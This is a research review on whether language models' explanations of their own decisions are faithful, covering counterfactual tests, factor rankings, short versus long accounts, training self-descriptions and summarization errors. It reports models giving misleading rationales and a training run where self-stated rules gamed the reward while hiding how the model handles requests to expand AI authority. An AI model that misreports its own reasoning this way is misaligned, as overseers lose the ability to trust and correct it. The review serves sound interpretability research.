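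Other evidence for privileged access is mixed. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Llama model learned to describe its own internal features from far less data than another model needed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that programs trained to interpret a model's internal states usually work better when they start as copies of that model. But a model seems to have no advantage in judging its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In an experiment described in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well.

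A model can predict its own answers better than an outsider can without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model asked about its answer to some question can simply work out the answer and describe it, without having observed how it reached that answer. This would still be useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do in a similar case, but it wouldn't show that the model can report its own reasons.

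### Asking for the smallest change

An explanation such as "He probably has heart disease, because his heart shows signs of poor blood supply during exercise" identifies roughly what mattered, but not how much would have to change for the answer to be different. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models for this information in the form of a *self-generated counterfactual*, an edited version of the record that would have led the model to the opposite answer.

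The researchers used three small artificial datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every possible combination of values for two to four features. The income data, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 records. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged every record. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's answer changed and could find the smallest edit that would reverse any decision.

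After each answer, the researchers asked the model for a counterfactual in two separate continuations of the conversation. One request did not limit the size of the edit, while the other asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer and explained how to measure it. They then gave the edited record to the model in a new conversation and counted the counterfactual as *valid* if the answer changed.

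On the income task, average validity was 97% when the models could make any edit, but 36% when they had to make the smallest one. Across all three tasks, the models found an exact smallest edit 2.9% of the time when any edit was allowed and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

When the models weren't asked for the smallest edit, they made edits that were far too large. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. All of its house-price edits changed its answer, but on average they were larger than necessary by 42% of the full range of the data. When asked for the smallest edit, o3 overshot by only 1% in the cases that worked, but most of its edits no longer changed the answer.

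Suppose a model judges a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk, but would have answered "low risk" for any reading below 120. "I would have answered low risk at 90" is true, but a doctor can learn from it only that the threshold is between 90 and 135. "My answer would have changed at 119" identifies the threshold. "My answer would have changed at 130" is just as precise, but it is false and would lead the doctor to expect a low-risk answer for a patient with a reading of 125.

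A loose claim is usually correct because many possible thresholds fit it. Very few fit a precise claim, so the model has to identify its own threshold to make a correct one. High accuracy on loose claims is therefore weak evidence that a model could give a correct precise explanation.

Mayne and colleagues (2025) looked for simpler causes of the failures. The pattern remained when they tried three other ways of measuring the size of an edit and 20 wordings of each request. Random variation in the answers didn't cause the failures, since 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question. Arithmetic errors didn't cause them either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four records in a separate test.

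They suspect that models don't try to predict their own behavior. In 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model compared possible edits correctly, but its reasoning never addressed whether an edit would change its own answer. It often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Ordinary training doesn't reward models for predicting what they would do in another conversation, so they have little reason to learn to do it.

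These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, although the study found no clear link between general ability and performance.

### Asking for the three most important factors

Many short explanations list the few factors that mattered most. Listing a factor can mean that it was *necessary* (changing it would change the decision) or *sufficient* (keeping it while removing the other information would preserve the decision).

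In the heart disease example, chest pain on exertion and the flat ST segment are both necessary for the model to answer yes, so neither is sufficient alone. When a loan applicant has two disqualifying debts, either debt is sufficient for a refusal, but neither is necessary. The explanation "because of your debts" leaves out that paying off only one of them wouldn't change the decision.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested both claims on two tasks, with 100 cases each. In one, a model read a client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated from 1 to 5 how risky a prompt was, and each prompt contained three or four risky passages of different kinds. The model also had to rank the three factors that had most influenced its decision, choosing from a fixed list.

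To score a factor for necessity, the researchers changed it and ran the model three times:

> necessity = runs with a different output / valid runs.

For sufficiency, they kept the factor, removed or masked the other features (or risky passages) and again ran the model three times:

> sufficiency = runs with the original output / valid runs.

The results cover eight models. Four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, and the others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

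| Measure | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Cases where an unlisted factor was more necessary than one on the list | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Cases where an unlisted factor was more sufficient than one on the list | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' rankings contain some information, but a reader can't rely on them to include the three strongest factors. The models had instructions to consider both what would happen if a factor changed and what would happen if only that factor were known, so confusion about what "important" meant probably doesn't explain all the errors.

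However, the figures for advisor choice probably exaggerate the problem. They compare the weakest of three listed factors with the strongest of 15 unlisted ones, and each score is based on at most three runs, so one of the 15 could easily score high by luck. The comparison is less demanding for prompt risk, where the list could omit at most one or two of the passages present.

Averages over many cases again look better than individual explanations. In advisor choice, the factors that models listed most often were generally the ones with the most influence, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. This would reassure someone auditing the whole system, but it doesn't tell a client why the model chose a particular advisor. The overall pattern was less reliable for prompt risk, where models named attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice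 had more influence on the ratings.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to list. As reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor explanations that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40%. The order of the listed factors did not improve as steadily.

### The general case against self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues make the most general argument against trusting self-explanations. They give three reasons to doubt that the explanations are faithful and three reasons to think that existing tests can't show whether they are.

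The failed counterfactuals support the claim that models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, since a model with good access should know roughly where its answer would change. The small advantage of self-explanations is evidence against a complete lack of access. But a model doesn't need such access to explain a decision faithfully, since it may have learned that it usually gives weight to exercise test results.

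They also argue that asking for an explanation may change the decision. The explanation can still be accurate about the decision the model then made, and researchers can avoid the problem by getting the answer first, as Mayne and colleagues (2025) did.

The remaining reason for doubt is that models flatter users, invent facts and rationalize. In the self-driving car case, for example, the rationale was convincing but misleading. But explanations improved predictions for every model tested, which would not happen if this tendency dominated. Mayne and colleagues (2026) also found that NSG mostly rose as developers trained the open model Olmo 3 to be an assistant, even though one might expect such training to make the tendency worse. Their questions, however, included no user opinions for the models to agree with, so the results provide little evidence about flattery.

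The first objection to the tests is that the same model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer may mean nothing. To estimate the effect of this randomness, Mayne and colleagues calculated the best possible score for a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that limit was an NSG of 77.8%, and the model achieved 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it. Testers can also repeat each question. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

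Another objection is that models are sensitive to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look similar to people. This is a serious problem for tests that insert random words, but it matters less for tests that change a patient's age or test results within a fixed template. In a check on one model and three datasets, rewording the instructions did not significantly change NSG. Neither study tested the effect of trivial changes to the records themselves.

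Finally, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that remove or alter parts of the input, because a model may fall back on general knowledge when information is missing and may behave strangely when text is unnatural. The objection applies to Pawar and colleagues' sufficiency test, which replaces 17 of a client's 18 features with "unknown". It is a weak objection to NSG, which mostly compares records taken from existing datasets. Herrewijnen and colleagues also concede that if a prediction stays the same after the supposedly decisive information is removed, this can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

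They conclude that self-explanations should serve mainly to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, or to offer arguments for people to evaluate. Evaluating an argument doesn't require knowing whether it influenced the model, so their doubts about faithfulness don't rule out the second use. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and without a suitable test nobody can tell which explanations are unfaithful, so their position depends on better tests.

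Alternatives to self-explanation don't always do better. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions beyond what the conversation alone allowed. MExGen, however, identified influential passages better than the models' own lists did. The evidence supports choosing a method to suit the claim being checked, rather than rejecting self-explanations in general.

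### Which studies varied the level

Mayne and colleagues (2026) asked for only one level of abstraction, usually by requesting a "detailed" explanation or assessment. For the Qwen models, they compared these explanations with the reasoning the models had written for themselves. The explanations were more useful to predictors, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. Hong and Roth's reading-comprehension experiment had the opposite result, but largely because the chains of thought gave predictors information about the passage. Chains of thought may not help in that way when the input is a medical or income record with a dozen features. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because a model's reasoning has a different purpose from an explanation written for a reader.

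Pawar and colleagues fixed the length of explanations at three factors. In an additional test, they asked GPT-5.4 without reasoning to rank every factor in 40 cases of each task. In 55% of the advisor cases, at least one factor ranked fourth or lower was more necessary than one of the top three. A longer list would have included these factors, though still in the wrong order. None of these studies uses a measure like F-AUROC, which gives a model a higher score for explaining well at several lengths.

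Mayne and colleagues (2025) came closest to varying the level for a single decision, since they made both requests after the same answer. They varied precision, not length or the coarseness of the concepts. Their results also show that comparing accounts can miss errors. A doctor who was told both "I would have answered low risk at 90" and "I would have answered low risk at 130" would have no reason to suspect that the second is false, because the two statements do not contradict each other.

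## Whether a model's short and long accounts agree

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The applicant asks for the reason in one sentence and is told her savings were too low. A loan officer asks for a full page, where the main reason is that she has been in her current job for only eight weeks, and her savings are mentioned only in passing. Both reasons are sensible, and neither reader sees the other's account. But the applicant will expect to get the loan once she saves more, while the officer will expect another refusal, so one of them must be wrong.

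If the two accounts had matched, the strength of that evidence would depend on whether their errors were independent. Suppose the one-sentence account and the one-page account each name the true deciding factor in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten other factors, both will name the same wrong factor in only 0.4% of cases, so a factor they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. If both accounts' errors instead come from the same mistaken assumption about how the model decides, the accounts always agree but are right only 80% of the time. Shared error is a real risk because the same model writes both accounts from the same record.

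Experiments that compare a model's short and long answers have mostly asked about facts and values, not about the reasons for a decision.

### Facts requested singly and in groups

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) built a test called SLAQ from 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure. A language model wrote five short factual questions about each article and one long question asking for all five facts, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters then answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time, as well as the 600 long ones. Another model marked each fact in their answers right or wrong.

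For nearly every model, the two marks matched for 73% to 78% of the facts. Two answers that contradict each other can still match, because a fact that the model got wrong both times counts as a match. In one example, the correct dates were 264 to 241 BCE, and the answers "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" would count as matching. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose this definition of a match to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has stored but fails to retrieve.

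They also report a signed score, the share of facts right both times minus the share wrong both times. It was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. A hypothetical model with 75% matching and a signed score of −0.25 would get 25% of the facts right both times, 50% wrong both times, and 25% right only once. Of the facts it got right at least once, it would therefore get only half right both times.

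All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of handling several requests accumulates, but the first questions may also have been easier, since most models scored only between 30% and 50% overall, even on single questions.

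Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, it was correct only 24% of the time. Errors may well lead to more errors, but some topics are also better known than others, and a run of correct answers is a sign of a well-known topic.

The researchers then examined four small Qwen models by switching off one internal component at a time to see which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both its short and long answers, the two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. The difference was modest (an average overlap of 0.32 compared with 0.27), but a simple classifier could use such measures to tell the two cases apart about three-quarters of the time. A model can therefore produce the same information differently when asked for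 a longer answer.

These are small models, so the percentages may not hold for today's much larger ones. A model could also have learned the correct answer to a factual question from its training text, but that text doesn't contain the reasons for the model's own decisions. Still, the study shows that a model's answers to the same question can't be assumed to agree.

### Values in short choices and long arguments

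In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied values, which are closer to reasons. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell people about her health. Telling them reflects values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet reflects privacy and independence. In the short format, a model only chose one of the two actions. The researchers used its choices to score the strength of each of 301 values, with a method designed to rate video game players from the results of team games.

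For the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values it considered most important. GPT-4o labeled the values in every argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

The study covered five model families with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Values inferred from the short choices correlated only weakly with those inferred from the long arguments. The long formats also correlated weakly with each other, although the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ranking from 5. Assistant training only modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers. On survey questions about public issues such as crime and automation, the rankings from different numbers of arguments agreed less than on the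 dilemmas.

The researchers measured the two formats differently, which would lower the correlation even for a perfectly consistent model. The comparisons between long formats don't have this problem because they used the same method. But the OLMo models ranked values inconsistently even when the researchers repeated an identical request, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of length.

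The study also found that models tended to write more specific arguments for values they favored less, sometimes because they added a counterargument. For example, a Qwen model that ranked avoiding conflict fairly low made the case for not confronting a friend, but then explained why respect and trust mattered more. If the same thing happens in self-explanations, a reader who takes the amount of detail as a sign of importance will misjudge which factors determined the decision.

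These rankings describe a model's general leanings, not its reasons for one choice. A model could choose to tell people about Emma's health and begin its long answer by citing honesty, so that its choice and its long answer agree on that dilemma. The two rankings might still differ, because the choice alone doesn't show whether honesty or courage mattered more.

### When the request changes the decision

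Short and long accounts can also conflict because they explain different decisions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The models had to give the letter of their choice, either alone, with one brief sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. The researchers compared the choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the higher average payoff.

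Most conversational models came closer to the ideal player when they had to add a sentence, but they often did worse with mathematics than with a sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, moving away from the ideal under both requests. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning generally changed less. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but two open reasoning models changed noticeably when asked for mathematics.

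The instructions mentioned the choice before the explanation. If the models kept to that order, the text of the explanation could not have affected the choice, so the request for an explanation must have made the difference. Ge and colleagues did not check the order, so some models may have explained first. The study also used only three pairs of gambles. In one pair the average payoffs are 33 and 32.64, so a very slight influence could change the choice.

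Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *CARE-Drive*. They gave GPT-4.1 an image and a description of a road where an automated car has been following a cyclist for 24 seconds. The car can overtake only by illegally crossing a double solid line, but most experts in an earlier study recommended overtaking in this situation. The prompt listed 13 considerations, including safety, legality and comfort, and told the model to weigh the benefits and risks of both options before deciding. They either limited its justification to a few sentences or allowed any length. The table shows how often the model chose to overtake in 30 runs.

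| Situation | Any length | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 40% | 3% |

With the limit, the model overtook more often on the empty road, so the limit did not simply make it more cautious. In a further test, the researchers varied the distance of an oncoming vehicle, the time spent behind the cyclist, whether another vehicle was waiting and whether the passenger was in a hurry. After controlling for these factors, they found that asking for a few sentences reduced the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 65.

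Suryana and colleagues also checked 360 explanations from the first round, half of them from a version of the prompt that asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In all of them, the model acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal, whether it had decided to overtake or stay behind. A reader who only checked whether the short and long explanations mentioned the same law would therefore have counted them as agreeing even when the decisions were opposite.

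The most likely cause is that the limit also restricted the reasoning the model wrote before deciding. The model took about 17 to 20 seconds to produce an unlimited answer but only 4 to 6 seconds to produce a short one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of thinking less, not of describing a finished decision more briefly. Users cannot easily see the difference, so someone who adds "explain in a few sentences" to a request may change the decision while thinking they are only choosing a format.

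### Settling the decision first

Researchers can prevent both problems by asking for the explanation only after the model has decided:

1. Ask for the decision, let the model reason as much as the task requires, and don't mention explanations, readers or length.
2. Save the conversation at that point.
3. Request each account in a separate copy of the saved conversation.

Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked models for two kinds of edit after the same answer. This meets the first condition for a successful set of accounts, which is that they all concern one decision.

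Agreement between the accounts is also more informative when separate copies of the model write them. If the model can see the sentence it wrote for a patient, it can write the doctor's page by expanding that sentence. The two accounts will probably agree, but only because the model based the second on the first. This may be fine for someone who only wants consistent documents, but it is a poor test of whether the model would give the same reasons twice.

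Like any explanation written after the answer, the accounts this procedure produces cannot be causally faithful. Because the model can no longer change its answer, it may also justify a mistake that explaining first would have revealed. In the gambling study, asking for one sentence seems to have improved many models' choices, and that benefit disappears if the request comes after the choice. Letting the model reason freely before it decides may recover much of the benefit. Overseers can also compare that reasoning with the later accounts, though the reasoning may itself be unfaithful.

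### Training self-descriptions to match behavior

Accounts requested at the right moment are comparable, but they can still be false. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve self-descriptions by rewarding a model when its descriptions of itself fit its behavior. The model describes how it handles a certain kind of request and separately responds to a request of that kind without seeing the description. A scoring procedure rates how well the two fit, and reinforcement learning uses the score to change the descriptions (*explanation training*), the responses (*behavior training*) or both.

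The first experiment used imaginary coins because their behavior is easy to score. The researchers taught a small Llama model to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model also learned to state that probability for half of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of those 50 and kept the remaining 10 for testing.

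Suppose the model produces *h* heads and *t* tails for a coin and states that its probability of heads is *p*. The reward is

> [*h* × log *p* + *t* × log(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*).

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, its average log score, using natural logarithms, is −0.61 when it states a 0.7 probability of heads, −0.69 when it states 0.5 and −0.76 when it states 0.9. It scores best by stating the frequency it actually produces, and nobody has to tell it the right answer.

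For the 10 test coins, the fit between stated and produced frequencies (*R*²) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A perfect fit scores 1, and stating the average for every coin scores 0. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so the reward worked about as well as teaching the model the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, which was about refusals, the model wrote a rule of two or three sentences for categories such as privacy or hate speech, stating what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions. No formula can compare such a rule with a response, so Pres and colleagues used the original model as a jury. They gave it eight different ethical outlooks, asked it under each one whether the response followed the rule, and averaged the verdicts. They expected jurors with different outlooks to disagree about a vague rule,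 which would lower its score.

To test the rules, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Explanation training raised the normalized simulatability gain (the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations removed) from −9% to 81%. Behavior training lowered the gain from −9% to −29%, but it also cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. Training both together raised the gain to 66% and cut the success rate to 3.5%.

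In another test, Gemini read each rule and wrote a request that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% afterwards. Some of this improvement may come from the rules becoming easier to follow. After training, the privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini tested it by asking how to obtain a stranger's Social Security number, which most assistants would refuse to explain. The 81% figure is more convincing because Gemini wrote the borderline requests without using the rules.

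The rules describe how the model treats a whole class of requests rather than why it made a particular decision. They are also similar in length. The study shows that training can make a model's coarse self-description match its behavior, but not that a more detailed description would match equally well.

### Training on one-word explanations

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* comes closer to the question of length, because the researchers trained models on the shortest possible explanations and then tested longer ones. They used two versions of Tulu 2, an assistant based on Llama 2, to classify the sentiment of social media posts, the topics of news headlines and the relations between pairs of sentences.

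The researchers had no true explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones. They hid each word of the input in turn, measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell, and treated the word with the largest effect as the reason for the answer. They then made three kinds of training example, in which the model names that word, blanks it out, or replaces it so that the answer should change. An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

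These are the pass rates for the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on sentiment.

| Form of explanation | One word, before training | One word, after | Any number of words, before | Any number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the important words | 14% | 26% | 23% | 44% |
| Blank them out | 11% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| Rewrite to change the answer | 30% | 60% | 35% | 50% |

The rates for one word are low partly because many answers don't depend on any single word. Even in a sample of the training data, explanations that named or blanked out a word passed only 30% of the time.

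The last two columns suggest that one-word training also improves longer explanations. But a model can raise its pass rate by listing more words, because removing more text is more likely to change the answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared explanations with the same number of words, from one to five. Only the models trained to name important words improved consistently at every length. Those models also improved on tasks they had not trained on, by 7 percentage points for pairs of sentences and 4 for news topics. The other two forms transferred poorly.

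Training on short explanations can therefore make longer ones more faithful, at least when both are lists of words. The two lists could still conflict and both pass, because the test scores each one separately and does not check whether the longer list includes the word from the shorter one. For example, a model might name "hate" when asked for one word, and "early" and "waking" when asked for several.

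### Training models to describe their own computations

The coins and the one-word explanations concern behavior observable from outside. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also trained models to answer questions about their internal workings. The models had to say what a given internal feature responds to (for example, "city names"), how the output would change if part of the model's internal activity were replaced, and how it would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed. The correct answers used in training came from existing interpretability tools.

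For the internal features of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the researchers rated from 0 to 100 how closely each description matched the tool's.

| Model writing the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative), trained | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (much larger), trained | 74 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40 |

Training made the largest difference. The close relative did as well as the model itself, which suggests that being similar to the model being explained matters more than being the same model. On a harder test that used complete internal states instead of single features, the model and its close relative each scored about 50, while the larger Llama scored 34 and Qwen3 scored 21.

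In the first row, a copy of the model changed by training writes the descriptions, but they are about the original, so strictly speaking the model is not explaining itself. The tool's descriptions are also imperfect. When the researchers measured how well a description predicted a feature's activity, the trained model's descriptions did slightly better than the tool's.

The three types of question somewhat resemble levels of explanation, since a description of a feature is much more detailed than a statement that the hint changed the answer. But the researchers trained a separate explainer for each type and never required the answers to be consistent with each other.

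### How a reward for agreement could go wrong

None of this training rewards a model for giving compatible short and long accounts of one decision. Self-CTRL rewards a fit between a description and behavior, and the other two studies train models to imitate the results of an external method. A developer could easily reward agreement by requesting a one-sentence account and a one-page account in separate copies of a conversation and having a judge score whether they name compatible causes. But many false pairs of accounts would also score well. The following pairs are invented accounts of the heart diagnosis, which in fact depended on two exercise findings.

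| One sentence | One page | Do they agree? | Do they predict the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of poor blood supply during exercise | Both exercise findings, with the small effects of age, cholesterol and blood pressure | Yes | Yes |
| His age | His age, with three paragraphs on how risk rises over time | Yes | No |
| His overall clinical picture | Every entry in the record, with no indication of which mattered | Yes | No |
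| Signs of poor blood supply during exercise | His cholesterol | No | Only the sentence does |

Rewarding agreement alone would score the first three pairs equally and penalize the fourth, although its sentence is faithful. Training on this reward might favor the second and third pairs, because a model can learn to repeat one familiar reason, or to avoid specific claims, more easily than it can learn what drove each decision.

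Pres and colleagues saw models take similar shortcuts. In early versions of the training, the models tended to give the principle "be safe" for every kind of request, which was arguably accurate but didn't indicate when they would refuse. The researchers responded by asking for specific criteria, separating the requests into categories and introducing the jury.

Even then, some rules scored well without addressing the subject of the request. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which products to prioritize. Before training, the model's rule for requests about human control of AI ruled out statements about its own inner workings. The model wrote the policy, and no juror accepted the pair. After explanation training, the rule for the same category ruled out instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide and physical harm. The model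 again wrote the policy, and all eight jurors accepted the pair, although their instructions were to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. A page that repeated the new rule with more examples would agree with it perfectly, but an overseer would learn nothing from it about how the model handles requests to give AI more authority.

Training can also produce agreement by changing the decisions. If the reward covers behavior too, a model whose accounts give the exercise findings as the only basis for a diagnosis could learn to ignore everything else. Its accounts would be faithful, but the diagnoses might be worse. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

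A better reward would score each account on how well it predicts the model's answers, using cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions. A younger man with both exercise findings would be one such case for the heart diagnosis. The choice of cases matters. When Pres and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3, the model complied with so many of the training requests that there were few refusals for a rule to explain, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

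If the short and long accounts both predict the model's answers correctly in every tested case, they cannot disagree about those cases, so a separate reward for agreement would add nothing there. The reward could still reveal conflicts in untested cases, and it is easy to compute because a judge only has to compare two texts. But in those cases it would reward the accounts just as much for agreeing when both are wrong.

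## What summarization shows about compressing and expanding an account

When a bank's model cuts a page of reasons down to one sentence, it does much the same thing as when it summarizes a news article. Summaries are far easier to study than explanations of decisions, because anyone who has the article can check the summary against it, while the process behind a decision is not a text that people can read.

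Research on summaries therefore uses "faithful" more narrowly, to mean only that the source supports everything in the summary. Suppose a model's one-page account wrongly attributes the heart diagnosis to the man's age. The summary "because of his age" would be faithful to the page but still give the wrong reason. A bad summary can also misrepresent a faithful account, and studies of summaries show how this usually happens.

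### Dropped qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries of journal abstracts and medical articles. They looked for summaries that broadened the original claims by applying a result about the people in a study to people in general, changing a finding from past to present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek's summary kept the restriction to those patients but called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option".

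Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one broad claim of this kind. The table gives the share of summaries that did, both when the researchers only asked for a summary and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

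Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model and human summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those doctors wrote for a medical journal's digest.

These figures count changes in wording, not how many readers were misled. In one example, the statement that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would find misleading. The models also date from early 2025 or before. But the same change of wording matters more in an explanation of a decision. If "In this record, two exercise findings decided the diagnosis" becomes "The model diagnoses heart disease from exercise tests", a claim about one man becomes a claim about every patient. A reader will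 then expect the model to treat a 35-year-old woman in the same way, which may not be true.

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression discards numerical values, exceptions and fine distinctions first. A summary might include the claim that a drug works against several related proteins but leave out the measurements of how well it works against each. Shortening an explanation could remove a threshold or an exception in the same way.

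### Omission and invention

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on chart summaries from a tool built into their records system. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

Comments are not a systematic count, and they probably understate omissions because a physician has to know the chart to notice that something is missing.

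One of the hallucinations was a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the chart said "moderate". In the terms used for the heart disease example, this is a distortion, because the chart did mention the narrowing. Distortions generally seem to be more common than inventions. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that 83% of the hallucinations in summaries by the more useful models it tested came from misreading the source, and 17% from adding outside facts.

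*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers 31 calls about patients with heart attacks. On several occasions, a doctor said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. A model's explanation of its own decision can contain the same kind of error. If the model considers a man's cholesterol in its reasoning but reaches its diagnosis on other grounds, a summary could wrongly list cholesterol among the reasons.

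### Length and position

Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, had 17 models summarize 30 documents from each of seven collections at three lengths. A program scored how consistent each summary was with its source, and a language model rated a sample of the summaries for quality.

| Length in tokens | Consistency score (0 to 1) | Quality rating (1 to 5) |
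|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.486 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 0.290 | 4.47 |
| 150 | 0.281 | 4.51 |

The judge rated the longer summaries higher, but they scored lower on consistency. Janakiraman and Ghoraani conclude that high-stakes uses call for short summaries. However, the consistency score may not be reliable enough to support this conclusion. It averaged only about 0.1 for summaries of patents and biomedical articles, even though the judge gave them average ratings of 4.34 and 3.93, so the scoring program may handle technical language badly.

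*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that short summaries also contain fewer errors simply because they have fewer words in which an error can occur. A summary with one error in ten claims is no more reliable, claim by claim, than one with two errors in twenty. In the same paper, a length limit reduced unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but raised it from 15.67% to 18.2% for Jais-70B.

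Errors in long summaries also tend to cluster near the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with each summary at most 30% as long as the original. They divided each summary into five equal parts, broke the sentences into single facts, and used another model to score how strongly the source supported each fact. For Llama 3.1's summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score fell from about 0.75 in the first part to 0.62 in the last. Mistral was an exception, with about 0.80 in the first part and 0.82 in the last.

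The scoring method compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so it may penalize closing sentences that correctly combine several pieces. But this can't be the full explanation, because the scores of long summaries written by people fell in the middle and recovered at the end. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as the summary grows. They found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral.

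*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, suggests that where errors appear in a summary depends on their type, so they aren't always at the end. Still, a long self-explanation usually starts with the main reasons and ends with the minor ones. If the last part is also the least accurate, a reader who asks for a full page instead of a paragraph gets extra detail that is less accurate than the rest. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy when they asked for five facts in one answer.

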